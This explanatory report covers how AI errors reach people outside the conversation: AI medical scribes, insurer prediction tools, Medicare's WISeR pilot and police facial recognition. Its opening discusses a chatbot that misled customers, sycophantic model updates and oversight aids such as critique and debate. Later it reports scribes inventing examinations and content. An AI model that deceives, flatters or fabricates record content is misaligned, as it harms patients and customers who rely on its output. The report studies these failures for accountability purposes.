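| Satisfaction straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people liked both chatbots about equally. Only the outcome revealed that one of them had been misleading its customers.

The person who got the wrong television also gave the rating. A doctor rating a note, by contrast, would need to learn what later happened to the patient and care enough to lower the score. A simulation could include the patient's outcome, but only if someone chose to add it. Real outcomes are often unavailable too. For example, an insurer that refuses a treatment seldom learns what the treatment would have done.

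### Critics, debates and rubrics

Researchers have proposed several aids for raters who know less than the system they judge. A critique model reads an output and lists its possible mistakes. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Specialists can also write a rubric in advance that lists what a good answer must contain, and a person or a program marks the answer against it. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of critique, debate and similar aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

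In the blood thinner example, a critique model could help the absent patient by pointing out that the note lists a drug for which he has not renewed his prescription. That would be useful to a doctor who has the prescription record but not the time to search it. If the only evidence is what the patient said, and no recording exists, the critique model has nothing to compare the note with.

In a debate, one system could argue for the patient, which would help if the doctor had little motive to do so. But debate experiments have relied on debaters who know more than the judge. In the earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, for example, the judges had not read the whole story. In this case, neither debater would know what the patient had said.

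Rubrics can also make up for a rater's lack of motive. A pharmacist could write that every note must state which drugs the patient has stopped taking, and the program would then lose reward for leaving this out, whether or not the doctor minds. Shapira and colleagues think their results support feedback based on explicit rules or on other models, which could avoid raters' biases. But whoever marks the note still has to know which drugs the patient stopped, or a confident false entry will get the same mark as a true one.

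If a doctor instead asks the model whether it is sure, and it changes its answer, the doctor learns little from the change without independent evidence. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that changes its answer after a challenge may be correcting a mistake or merely giving way, and that the two look the same from outside.

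A more promising approach, suggested by Lang and colleagues, is to mix a few expensive ratings based on full information with cheap ones based on partial information. A developer of note-writing software could record some appointments, with consent, and pay those patients to check the drafts against the recordings. This would involve affected people in training and give an estimate of how often the notes are false, which doctors could also use. In Lang and colleagues' model, a rater who knows exactly how the system behaves judges it correctly on average, even with a partial view.

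No experiment described here has tested such an arrangement, or measured whether critique, debate or rubrics reduce harm to someone outside the conversation.

### What developers promise third parties

Both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes models that are useful to users and developers. It covers other people under a separate goal of preventing serious harm "to users or others", which also appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. A patient or an applicant is one of the "others". It is less clear whether one false line in a note counts as serious harm, especially when the model has no information about what the doctor will do with it.

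Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Claude should help its "principals", who include the businesses that build products on it and the users of those products. It should also give weight to the interests of others, such as third parties in the conversation. When an insurer's employee uses Claude, for example, it should help the employee while giving weight to the policyholder's interests. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but the company notes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A hospital that buys a specialised model should ask which rules apply.

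These commitments could influence training, since a developer can reward a model for following them. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution's primary audience is Claude itself. But a reward signal can override a written rule. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Users could see the flattery and complain about it, but a policyholder whose interests a model neglected would probably never see the conversation.

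The documents also do not clearly give that person a legal claim. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as a tool for alignment (shaping the model's behaviour), not as a source of legal liability.

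## What can patients see and correct?

The patient whose note wrongly lists a blood thinner told his doctor that he had stopped taking it, so he can recognise the error if he reads the note. US law lets him read it and ask for a correction. A patient whose insurer stops paying for her nursing home is less able to check the decision, because the insurer compares her with other patients whose records she cannot see.

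### From a conversation to a medical record

An AI scribe drafts a doctor's note of a patient's visit. A phone or computer records the conversation, speech recognition software transcribes it, and a language model writes the note from the transcript, usually under headings such as history, examination, diagnosis and plan. The doctor reads, edits and signs the draft. It is then the doctor's own account of the visit, and later doctors and insurers will rely on it.

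Errors can enter at each step. The speech software may mishear the name of a drug. The language model can go wrong even with a perfect transcript, because it has to choose what to keep. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice software in dentistry and other health care, points out that a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, but a medical record requires judgement about what is safe to leave out.

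*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of errors from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. One draft note omitted a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Another included a history of osteoporosis for which there was no evidence. A third listed the spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's.

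AI scribes can also repeat an interpreter's mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a 2026 simulation, interpreters made 20 errors while translating between doctors and patients. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. Of the 10 errors in translating the patient's words, one scribe repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10. The patient is best placed to spot these errors, but a patient who needs an interpreter may also be unable to read the English note and so may never spot them.

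### How often the notes are wrong

In the California pilot, 31 doctors volunteered to use a scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of their own drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had misattributed real remarks or wrongly included them. In 5.3% of drafts, at least one error posed a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it.

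Those figures describe drafts, before the doctors corrected them. In separate data on 960 notes, doctors left 15% unedited. They may not have been careless, since the doctors had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts they rated. But they were comparing the drafts with their own memories, so they would have missed anything that they had forgotten and the software had left out.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, compared notes with transcripts instead. They put 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors, some came from a collection of American encounters, and the researchers wrote the rest. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each one it proposed. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes.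 A doctor on the research team checked 21 of the surviving errors and upheld 20. An independent clinician checked 12 and upheld them all.

Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the scribes also included physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note described an examination of the rash. Because the scribes had no access to patient records, they invented some names and dates that a hospital's system might have filled in. Excluding these invented names and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

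The rate also depends heavily on how an error is defined. When Fox and colleagues changed an AI reviewer's instructions from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error, depending on the standard.

Studies that count sentences produce much lower numbers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes contained invented content. If each sentence in a 25-sentence note independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one invention would be

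1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ ≈ 31%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that over 98% of the sentences in its notes contain no made-up information, even if nearly a third of the notes contain some.

Doctors make mistakes in notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor in which raters found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In another comparison they cite, thirty raters who did not know who wrote each note scored eleven AI scribes below human note-takers on every measure of quality. Humans did better in both comparisons, but neither result suggests that patients can safely skip reading notes written by humans.

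The recording would be the best evidence in a dispute about a note, but it may no longer exist. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, a company whose scribe many American clinicians used, erased the audio for "data safety reasons". Deletion protects patients, who may mention family matters that have no place in a medical file, but it also prevents anyone from later checking whether the doctor examined the rash. Practice varies between vendors and clinics, and federal privacy law does not require a clinic to keep the audio, so patients who might want it are better off asking at the visit.

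### Reading the record and asking for a correction

In 2020, OpenNotes, a research group that promotes access to medical notes, published a survey of patients at three American health systems. About one in five of those who had read a note said it contained a mistake, and about 40% of these patients considered the mistake serious. The survey predates the spread of AI scribes and did not check whether the reported mistakes were real, but it does show that many patients can read a note critically.

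Access has become easier since then. Federal rules that took effect in April 2021 prohibit most health care providers from unreasonably withholding electronic records, and many patients can now open a note online soon after the doctor signs it. The older privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health information, gives patients a right to copies of their records, normally within 30 days.

HIPAA also lets patients request an amendment. The clinic has 60 days to respond and can extend this once by 30 days. If it agrees, it must add or link the correction to the record and make reasonable efforts to inform people who may rely on the old version. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but it must explain why in writing. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the clinic must include whenever it discloses the disputed information in future.

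The organisation whose doctor signed the note therefore decides whether it is wrong. That may work well for the blood thinner, because the pharmacy's records would support the patient. It works less well for an examination that never took place. The patient is certain it didn't happen, but the signed note records it, and the doctor has seen a hundred people since and may not remember. If the clinic decides the note is correct, she can have her objection attached to it, but the false examination stays in the record.

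Some errors are also invisible to the patient. She would notice an unfamiliar diagnosis, but she may not notice that the note leaves out a symptom she mentioned in passing, especially if she doesn't know the symptom matters.

### How nH Predict arrives at a discharge date

An insurer may rely on these records when it decides whether to keep paying for care. nH Predict calculated Frances Walter's 16.6 days by comparing her with earlier patients. The exact formula is not public, but a simple average can illustrate the difficulty.

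Suppose ten earlier patients resembled Walter and stayed for 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 20, 30 and 38 days. Their average stay was 16.6 days, but three stayed 20 days or more. The average could help a nursing home plan its beds and still be badly wrong for one patient. It also measures how long people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. If insurers had ended some of those stays too soon, the average would be too low, and a program trained on those stays would recommend ending more stays too soon.

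To challenge such an estimate, Walter would need to know which facts about her were used, who the comparison patients were and how much the length of their stays varied. A letter stating that she has recovered enough to leave includes none of this information.

### What the nH Predict lawsuit can reveal

In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict instead of doctors to refuse care, in breach of its insurance contracts. UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the defendants also reserved the right to argue that federal Medicare law overrides all the claims, that the patients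 did not complete the required appeals, and that they sued the wrong party.

The judge had already ruled that federal law overrides several of the claims. The rest depend on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court therefore has to determine who made those decisions, and it could do so without ruling on whether the estimates were accurate.

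This limits what the patients can obtain. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, what savings the company expected from it, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company also had to produce performance and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend how long care should last, which could show whether they worked under the 1% target. But UnitedHealth may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool.

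This line is defensible for a contract claim, because if physicians really made every decision, the tool's accuracy doesn't affect whether UnitedHealth kept its promise. But even families who have spent more than two years in court cannot test the tool's estimates.

The case is still some way from trial. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, the company needed an extra month to collect records going back nearly nine years. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence to support a class action. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence against claims that members overpaid for their insurance. At that point the court had not ruled whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

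### WISeR, a pilot that pays for refusals that stand

Walter and the patients in the lawsuit had private Medicare Advantage plans. Traditional, government-run Medicare has seldom required doctors to seek approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot of advance approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Doctors in those states must now seek approval for 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain, or risk not being paid. A technology company in each state reviews the requests, and CMS encourages these companies to use AI.

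CMS set out the terms in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). A company receives a percentage of the money that Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. In a hypothetical example, the percentage is 10 and past claims for an injection averaged $400. If Medicare's ordinary contractors already refused 3% of these claims, CMS credits the company with 97% of the saving:

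$400 × 0.97 × 10% = $38.80 for each refusal that stands.

The company earns nothing when it approves a request. It also does not keep the $38.80 from a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request and the company approves it, or if the patient has the injection anyway and wins an appeal over the bill. If the company wrongly refuses 100 requests and 40 later succeed in one of these ways, it still earns $2,328 from the other 60.

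CMS defends this arrangement by arguing that traditional Medicare rewards doctors for doing too much, because it pays them for each service. The agency cites an estimate that the programme spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, and an earlier approval scheme for routine ambulance trips that cut spending without measurable harm to patients. To discourage wrongful refusals, CMS says it will audit the companies, pay them less for poor quality, and expel them if necessary.

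A low quality score cuts a company's pay by only 5–10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF sued CMS for records of the pilot and released about 1,000 pages of them in September, including the document with this figure, as Cohen (2026) reports in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. In the example, a company with a poor score would still earn at least $34.92 for each refusal.

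The main safeguard is that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, although software may approve a request by itself. This is stronger than a general commitment to keep a human involved, because it applies to the decisions that hurt patients. However, the clinician works for a company that earns money only when requests are refused.

### What the first months of WISeR show

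Patients in the six states have received less of the targeted care. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) describes a study that compared health records from those states with records from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

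Refusals may account for only part of the drop. One of the researchers, Michael Barnett, suggested that doctors may be adapting to the new system. A doctor who expects a refusal may stop proposing the treatment, and the patient then has no refusal to question.

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. Some refusals may reflect missing paperwork rather than a medical judgement. In Texas, a *Washington Post* analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) found that 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, so more than half of those not approved at first were approved later.

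Patients did not always receive the notice CMS had promised them. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters CMS sent to four of the companies between January and March. CMS had learned that Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a letter, and in Washington some letters were blank or incomplete. The Arizona and New Jersey companies replied that they had largely fixed the problems, which they blamed mostly on the rushed start. The warning letters do not show whether anyone lost necessary care as a result.

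In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. So a patient in WISeR cannot assume that AI assessed her request, even though the government presents the program as an AI pilot.

WISeR is still running, but Congress could end it. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and Hanson notes that opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot.

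### A patient who learned about the AI at the third refusal

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, has a narrowed spinal canal and is in pain whenever he stands. His doctor planned a minor procedure that included a steroid injection. On 24 February 2026, Virtix refused to approve the injection, which held up the whole treatment. Fu reports in *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* that Magnuson did not know why.

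Virtix refused all three requests from Magnuson's doctors, who sent more documents after the first refusal. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, writes that Magnuson learned AI was involved only at the third refusal. He was outraged, and understood that a "bot" had made the decision.

CMS and its contractor, Virtix, give a different account. The agency's rules require a clinician to review every refusal. Virtix told Fu that it uses AI only to approve requests and that a board-certified physician takes part in every refusal. CMS told Fu that it monitors delays and will refine the pilot "as appropriate".

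Both accounts could be partly right. A program might have declined to approve Magnuson's request and passed it to a physician, who refused it. The physician would have made the decision, but might have looked at the request less favourably because the software had not approved it. To find out, Magnuson would need to see the program's output and what the physician did with it. Even his doctor is not entitled to that information, because CMS's rules state that the only data doctors receive from the pilot is the approval or refusal of each request.

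Magnuson also could not appeal at this stage. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and can ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. But a formal appeal is possible only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has refused the bill, which the patient may then have to pay. In *AHA Comments on CMS WISeR Model*, the American Hospital Association objected that members of private Medicare Advantage plans, unlike patients in traditional Medicare, can appeal as soon as an insurer refuses a request.

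### Who must tell patients about AI, and who may refuse care

No federal law requires an insurer to disclose that an algorithm influenced a refusal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims*. Federal rules and several state laws do control who may refuse care, and some states require doctors or clinics to tell patients about AI:

| Rule | Took effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
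| Federal rules for Medicare Advantage | January 2024 | Insurers must consider the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other suitable professional must review medical refusals |
| California, AB 3030 | January 2025 | Clinics must label AI-written messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them |
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary |
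| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | Companies that review care for insurers may not let an automated system make any part of a refusal |
| Texas, SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell patients and must review any records the AI creates |
| Texas, HB 149 | January 2026 | Providers must tell patients about AI used in their treatment by the day it begins, except in an emergency |

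CMS explained in February 2024 guidance that, under Medicare Advantage rules, an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. The rule came too late for Walter. It would also have been hard for her to enforce, because she would have had to show that the medical director relied only on the predicted 16.6 days.

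California's exception for reviewed messages lets a doctor's review replace telling the patient that AI wrote the message. That is reasonable if the doctor catches the errors. But in the simulation with AI-drafted messages, most doctors missed any given planted error, and under this law their patients would have had no warning that AI wrote the reply.

The state laws on refusals do little for people on Medicare. Kuzma (2026), in *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, notes that Washington, Texas and Arizona, which are all in the WISeR pilot, bar AI from refusing care by itself. But traditional Medicare is a federal programme, and federal law also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. Magnuson's protection against an automated refusal therefore comes from CMS's agreement with Virtix, and he depends on CMS to enforce it.

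## What can defendants find out about AI used against them?

People accused of crimes have stronger rights to information than Keith Magnuson had when Medicare's contractor refused his injection. Prosecutors must share certain evidence with the defence, and defence lawyers can question witnesses. But if police used AI only to choose a suspect and built the case from other evidence, the defendant may never learn that AI was involved.

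### From a photograph to a witness

A police facial recognition search begins with a probe photo, an image of the unknown person, often taken from a security camera. An officer may crop or brighten it. The software compares the face with those in a database and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. The database may hold mugshots, driver's licence photos or images from the web. An officer or analyst picks one candidate. Detectives may then show a witness a line-up that includes that person's photo.

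*State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), a New Jersey Supreme Court opinion, cites the biometrics expert Michael King, who explained that facial recognition systems find similarities between photos and that police may set a low threshold to fill the list of candidates. The software therefore does not identify anyone. Suppose a system wrongly lists one stranger in every 100,000. A search of a million photos would then list about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit was in the database. If he wasn't in it, every candidate would be innocent, and the top one would be the stranger who looked most like him.

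Police use a line-up to test their suspicion against a witness's memory. If an informant names a man and a witness then picks him out of six photos, the two pieces of evidence support each other. The test is much weaker when facial recognition software chose the man, because he probably resembles the culprit more than the other five do, and the witness may only be noticing the same resemblance. Yu and Wessler write in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* that line-ups tainted in this way contributed to the wrongful arrests of at least seven people in the United States.

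A jury may hear a witness identify the defendant without learning that facial recognition software selected him first. In *State v. Arteaga*, a New Jersey robbery case, two witnesses separately picked out Francisco Arteaga's photo after a search with the software had led detectives to him. Their agreement would normally be strong evidence, but a defence lawyer who knew about the search could point out that both had looked at a face the software had selected.

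### How police leave out the search

The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) draws on records from police in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 investigations that used the software. Officers routinely failed to tell defendants about it, and their reports often credited "investigative means" or a human source instead.

Miami's police ran 2,500 searches with AI software over four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only one in 16 of the people arrested, or about a dozen, had been told about the software. The one-in-16 figure is approximate because some searches only looked for the social media accounts of known suspects, and reporters could not reach everyone.

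Police departments told the Post that they don't have to disclose facial recognition searches because a search only provides a lead and they never arrest anyone on a match alone. The department in Coral Springs, Florida, attaches a message to each result telling officers not to document it. Its deputy chief said the department would disclose the source of a lead if asked in a criminal case. But a lawyer who doesn't know about a search has little reason to ask, and one who does ask may not get an answer. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) cites a 2025 Michigan decision to support the point that courts have refused such requests as "too speculative".

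It is practical for police to tell defendants when they have used AI. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use since a 2022 state law began requiring it. After seeing the Post's findings, Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure, but the prosecutors would not commit to reviewing the 186 earlier cases.

Kimberlee Williams's arrest shows how information about the use of AI can be lost before a case reaches court. Her side of the story comes from Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security camera image to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software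 and replied with the name and photo of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

The investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation, so the unexplained search result began to look like another police force's finding. Detectives compared the photos by eye and thought Williams looked like the suspect. They did not check whether she had been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. They also did not mention the software when they applied for an arrest warrant.

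Military police found the warrants during an identity check in June 2021, when Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a base. She spent six months in jail in two states and lost her job. When prosecutors dropped the last charges that December, the jail released her onto the street in Maryland with no phone or money.

Williams is one of 14 people in the United States publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match. That count leaves out anyone who never learned about the search.

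### Favourable evidence

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. This includes evidence that would undermine a prosecution witness. On appeal, a defendant must usually show a reasonable probability that the undisclosed evidence would have changed the result.

This duty depends on prosecutors knowing what the police did. Miami's chief prosecutor told the Post that police had not informed her office about facial recognition in the vast majority of cases. Courts also disagree about whether *Brady* covers these searches.

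*Lynch v. State* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2018) shows how hard the test can be to meet. In 2015, two undercover officers in Jacksonville bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who called himself "Midnight", and one of them secretly photographed him with a phone. A crime analyst ran the photo through facial recognition software. The highest-ranked candidate was Willie Lynch, whom the program gave one star for likelihood. The analyst did not know how many stars were possible or how the program worked. She sent the officers Lynch's photo and criminal record, and they decided he was Midnight.

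Lynch's whole defence was that the police had the wrong man. According to Police1, the arrest report mentioned only a mugshot system, and the defence learned of the other candidates months later by questioning the detectives and the analyst under oath. Lynch asked for the other candidates' photos, but the trial judge refused. A jury convicted him, and he received eight years in prison.

The appeal court found no *Brady* violation. Lynch could not show that the other people resembled him, so he could not show that their photos would have helped. His own lawyer had not wanted to call the analyst, fearing she would support the officers' account. The jury had also compared the officer's photo with Lynch himself.

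The jury's comparison is the court's best reason. The court's point about resemblance is much weaker, because Lynch could not describe photos that the prosecution had kept from him. Another candidate might have looked more like Midnight than Lynch did, or none might have looked similar. The court did not examine the photos to find out. The Florida Supreme Court never ruled on the argument, because it decided in 2019 that it lacked jurisdiction to review the case (Rijock, 2019, *Court Ruling Denying Criminal Defendant Access to Nonmatches*).

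### A conviction reversed in Maryland

A Maryland appeal court reached a different result in August 2025 without relying on *Brady*. In February 2023 a man robbed a phone shop in Rockville and punched the sales assistant. Police arrested Craig Johnson three days later. At his home they found shoes that appeared to match the robber's, but they did not find the robber's distinctive jacket. The assistant did not identify him until the trial, when she said she was 100% certain.

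Eight days before that trial, after Johnson had spent almost a year in jail, prosecutors disclosed that a facial recognition search had produced his name. They supplied a three-page email and said they had nothing else. They did not know which program the police had used. The trial judge offered to postpone the case, but Johnson did not want to wait longer in jail, so the trial went ahead and the jury convicted him.

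*Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland* (Nazarian, 2025) reversed Johnson's conviction. The search mattered even though the jury never heard about it, because it had led police to watch Johnson's house, search it and arrest him. A postponed trial would have been "the same trial as the one Mr. Johnson had, just later", because the defence had no information to work with.

The court did not decide whether prosecutors had violated *Brady*, because they had disclosed too little for anyone to tell whether the search favoured Johnson. It relied instead on a Maryland rule that requires prosecutors to disclose relevant information about how their witnesses identified a defendant before trial, whether or not it helps the defendant. That rule explains much of the difference from Lynch's case, since under *Brady* a defendant's claim can fail because he cannot show what the missing information would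 have proved.

The opinion is unreported, so it does not bind other courts. Since October 2024, however, Maryland law has required prosecutors to disclose any facial recognition search relevant to a case. Under *Md. Code, Crim. Proc. § 2-504* (2024), they must name the systems and databases and provide the results "that led to further investigative action". EDRM's *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (2026) says this duty applies even if the defence makes no request, and that a court can exclude evidence as a sanction. But the law may not cover the photos Lynch wanted to see, which were of candidates the police ignored.

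### What New Jersey prosecutors must hand over

In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court gave defendants a broader right in *Miles*. A gunman had killed Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City in 2021. A police informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in footage from nearby as "Fat Daddy" and gave them his Instagram username. Police ran the profile photo through facial recognition software and found Tybear Miles.

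The records show two searches, each with ten results. One ranked Miles eighth. In the other, the top five results were different photos of him, and the remaining five were of other people. The informant then identified the man in Miles's mugshot as Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in footage from about ninety minutes before the shooting, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

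Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial and the informant's tip would have led them to Miles anyway. The argument has some merit, since a sister who recognises her brother is a much better witness than a stranger choosing from a line-up. But her evidence places Miles with the victim's group earlier that evening and does not show who fired.

The court unanimously ordered disclosure. Justice Fasciale explained that the search could help Miles challenge the witnesses' identifications, question how police had investigated, and argue that someone else was responsible. Miles had asked for the same 13 items that an appeal court had granted Arteaga in 2023. The justices rejected a fixed checklist, but said that basic information of this kind will be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. For Miles, the decision works out as follows:

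| Information | What it could help the defence to check | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Software's name, maker, version and published error rates | Whether this version performs well in independent tests | Prosecutors must disclose |
| Details of the database, and the operator's training and notes | Who could appear in the results, and how the operator chose | Prosecutors must disclose |
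| Original and edited probe photos | Whether editing changed the face | Prosecutors must disclose |
| Candidates' photos, ranks and scores | Whether someone else was a closer match | Prosecutors must disclose; they had already supplied part |
| Source code and other proprietary information | How the software compares faces | Miles must first show a particular need |

The court also did not decide what happens if prosecutors cannot produce the information, so the trial judge would have to choose a remedy. Prosecutors may well be unable to produce it, since Miles had received only four pages of search results and the state police said they had no record of a search in his case.

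Arteaga had faced the same difficulty when the New York City police, who had run the search in his case, declined to share the details. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) explains that the New Jersey court had no power over them. Prosecutors reduced the charges, and after about four years in jail awaiting trial, Arteaga pleaded guilty to robbery. He told the Post that he was innocent and wanted to get back to his two children.

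*Miles* binds only New Jersey's courts, but judges elsewhere are considering similar requests. Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest* describes a July 2026 case in Washington. Police ran a shooting suspect's image through Clearview, a program whose database holds 70 billion public images, and then through their own mugshot database, where they identified Marquis Foster. The victim picked Foster from a line-up. The judge told prosecutors to give the court and the defence more information about the process.

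### Trade secrets and supervised inspection

Companies that sell software to police often treat its workings as trade secrets, and prosecutors can cite trade secrecy to refuse a defence request for information. Lesley describes a 2019 case in which New York police used facial recognition to find a man who had stolen a pair of socks. When he asked about the search, prosecutors replied that disclosure would violate trade secret protections.

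A court can let the defence examine a company's secret code without revealing it to competitors. Under a protective order, a judge may let a named expert inspect the code at a supervised location and give the defendant an opinion on it. The judge may also forbid copying and punish anyone who shares the code.

New Jersey's test comes from *State v. Pickett* (2021), a case about software that analyses mixtures of DNA. The party that wants secrecy must first show good cause, and the defendant must then show a particular need for the information. The judge considers whether an expert supports the request, how specific it is, and whether a protective order would keep the information safe. In *Miles*, the trial judge ordered the source code disclosed without applying this test, so the Supreme Court reversed that part of the order. Miles can ask again once he knows which software the police used.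 His lawyer had told the justices that he didn't know how helpful the code would be.

In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to let the defence examine the source code of its DNA program under a protective order. The defence's expert found that the program discarded some data in a way the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory maintained that its results were reliable, but nobody outside it could have raised the issue without seeing the code.

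An expert may learn little from a facial recognition program's code alone. These programs usually rely on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, so reading the code would not tell her why one search ranked Miles eighth. She could learn more by running the same version on differently edited copies of the probe photo, or on photos of people whose identities she already knows. A protective order could allow these tests too, but the defendant would need a lawyer who knew to ask for them and money to pay the expert.

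Lawmakers can also remove the trade secret objection. Lesley points to an Idaho law that gives defendants access to the records and data behind the risk scores judges use before trial and bars companies from withholding them as trade secrets.

### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis knew that the court had used software in his case. Prosecutors in Wisconsin had accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, the program that predicts rearrest. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

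Loomis could see his scores and check the information behind them, which came from his own answers and public records. If COMPAS had the wrong number of earlier arrests, he could say so. But the developer treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not find out how much each answer counted or how the program took account of his sex. He argued that this denied him due process.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, partly because Loomis could correct the inputs. It also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have found that the program rates minority defendants as high-risk disproportionately often. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

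A right to correct the inputs helps less when nobody will disclose how they affect the score. In 2017, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after the parole board turned him down. He could prove the mistake, but without the formula he could not show how much it had raised his score. The warnings that Wisconsin requires would not have given him this information, because they tell judges to be cautious about every score without showing which ones are wrong.

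### A proposed rule for AI evidence

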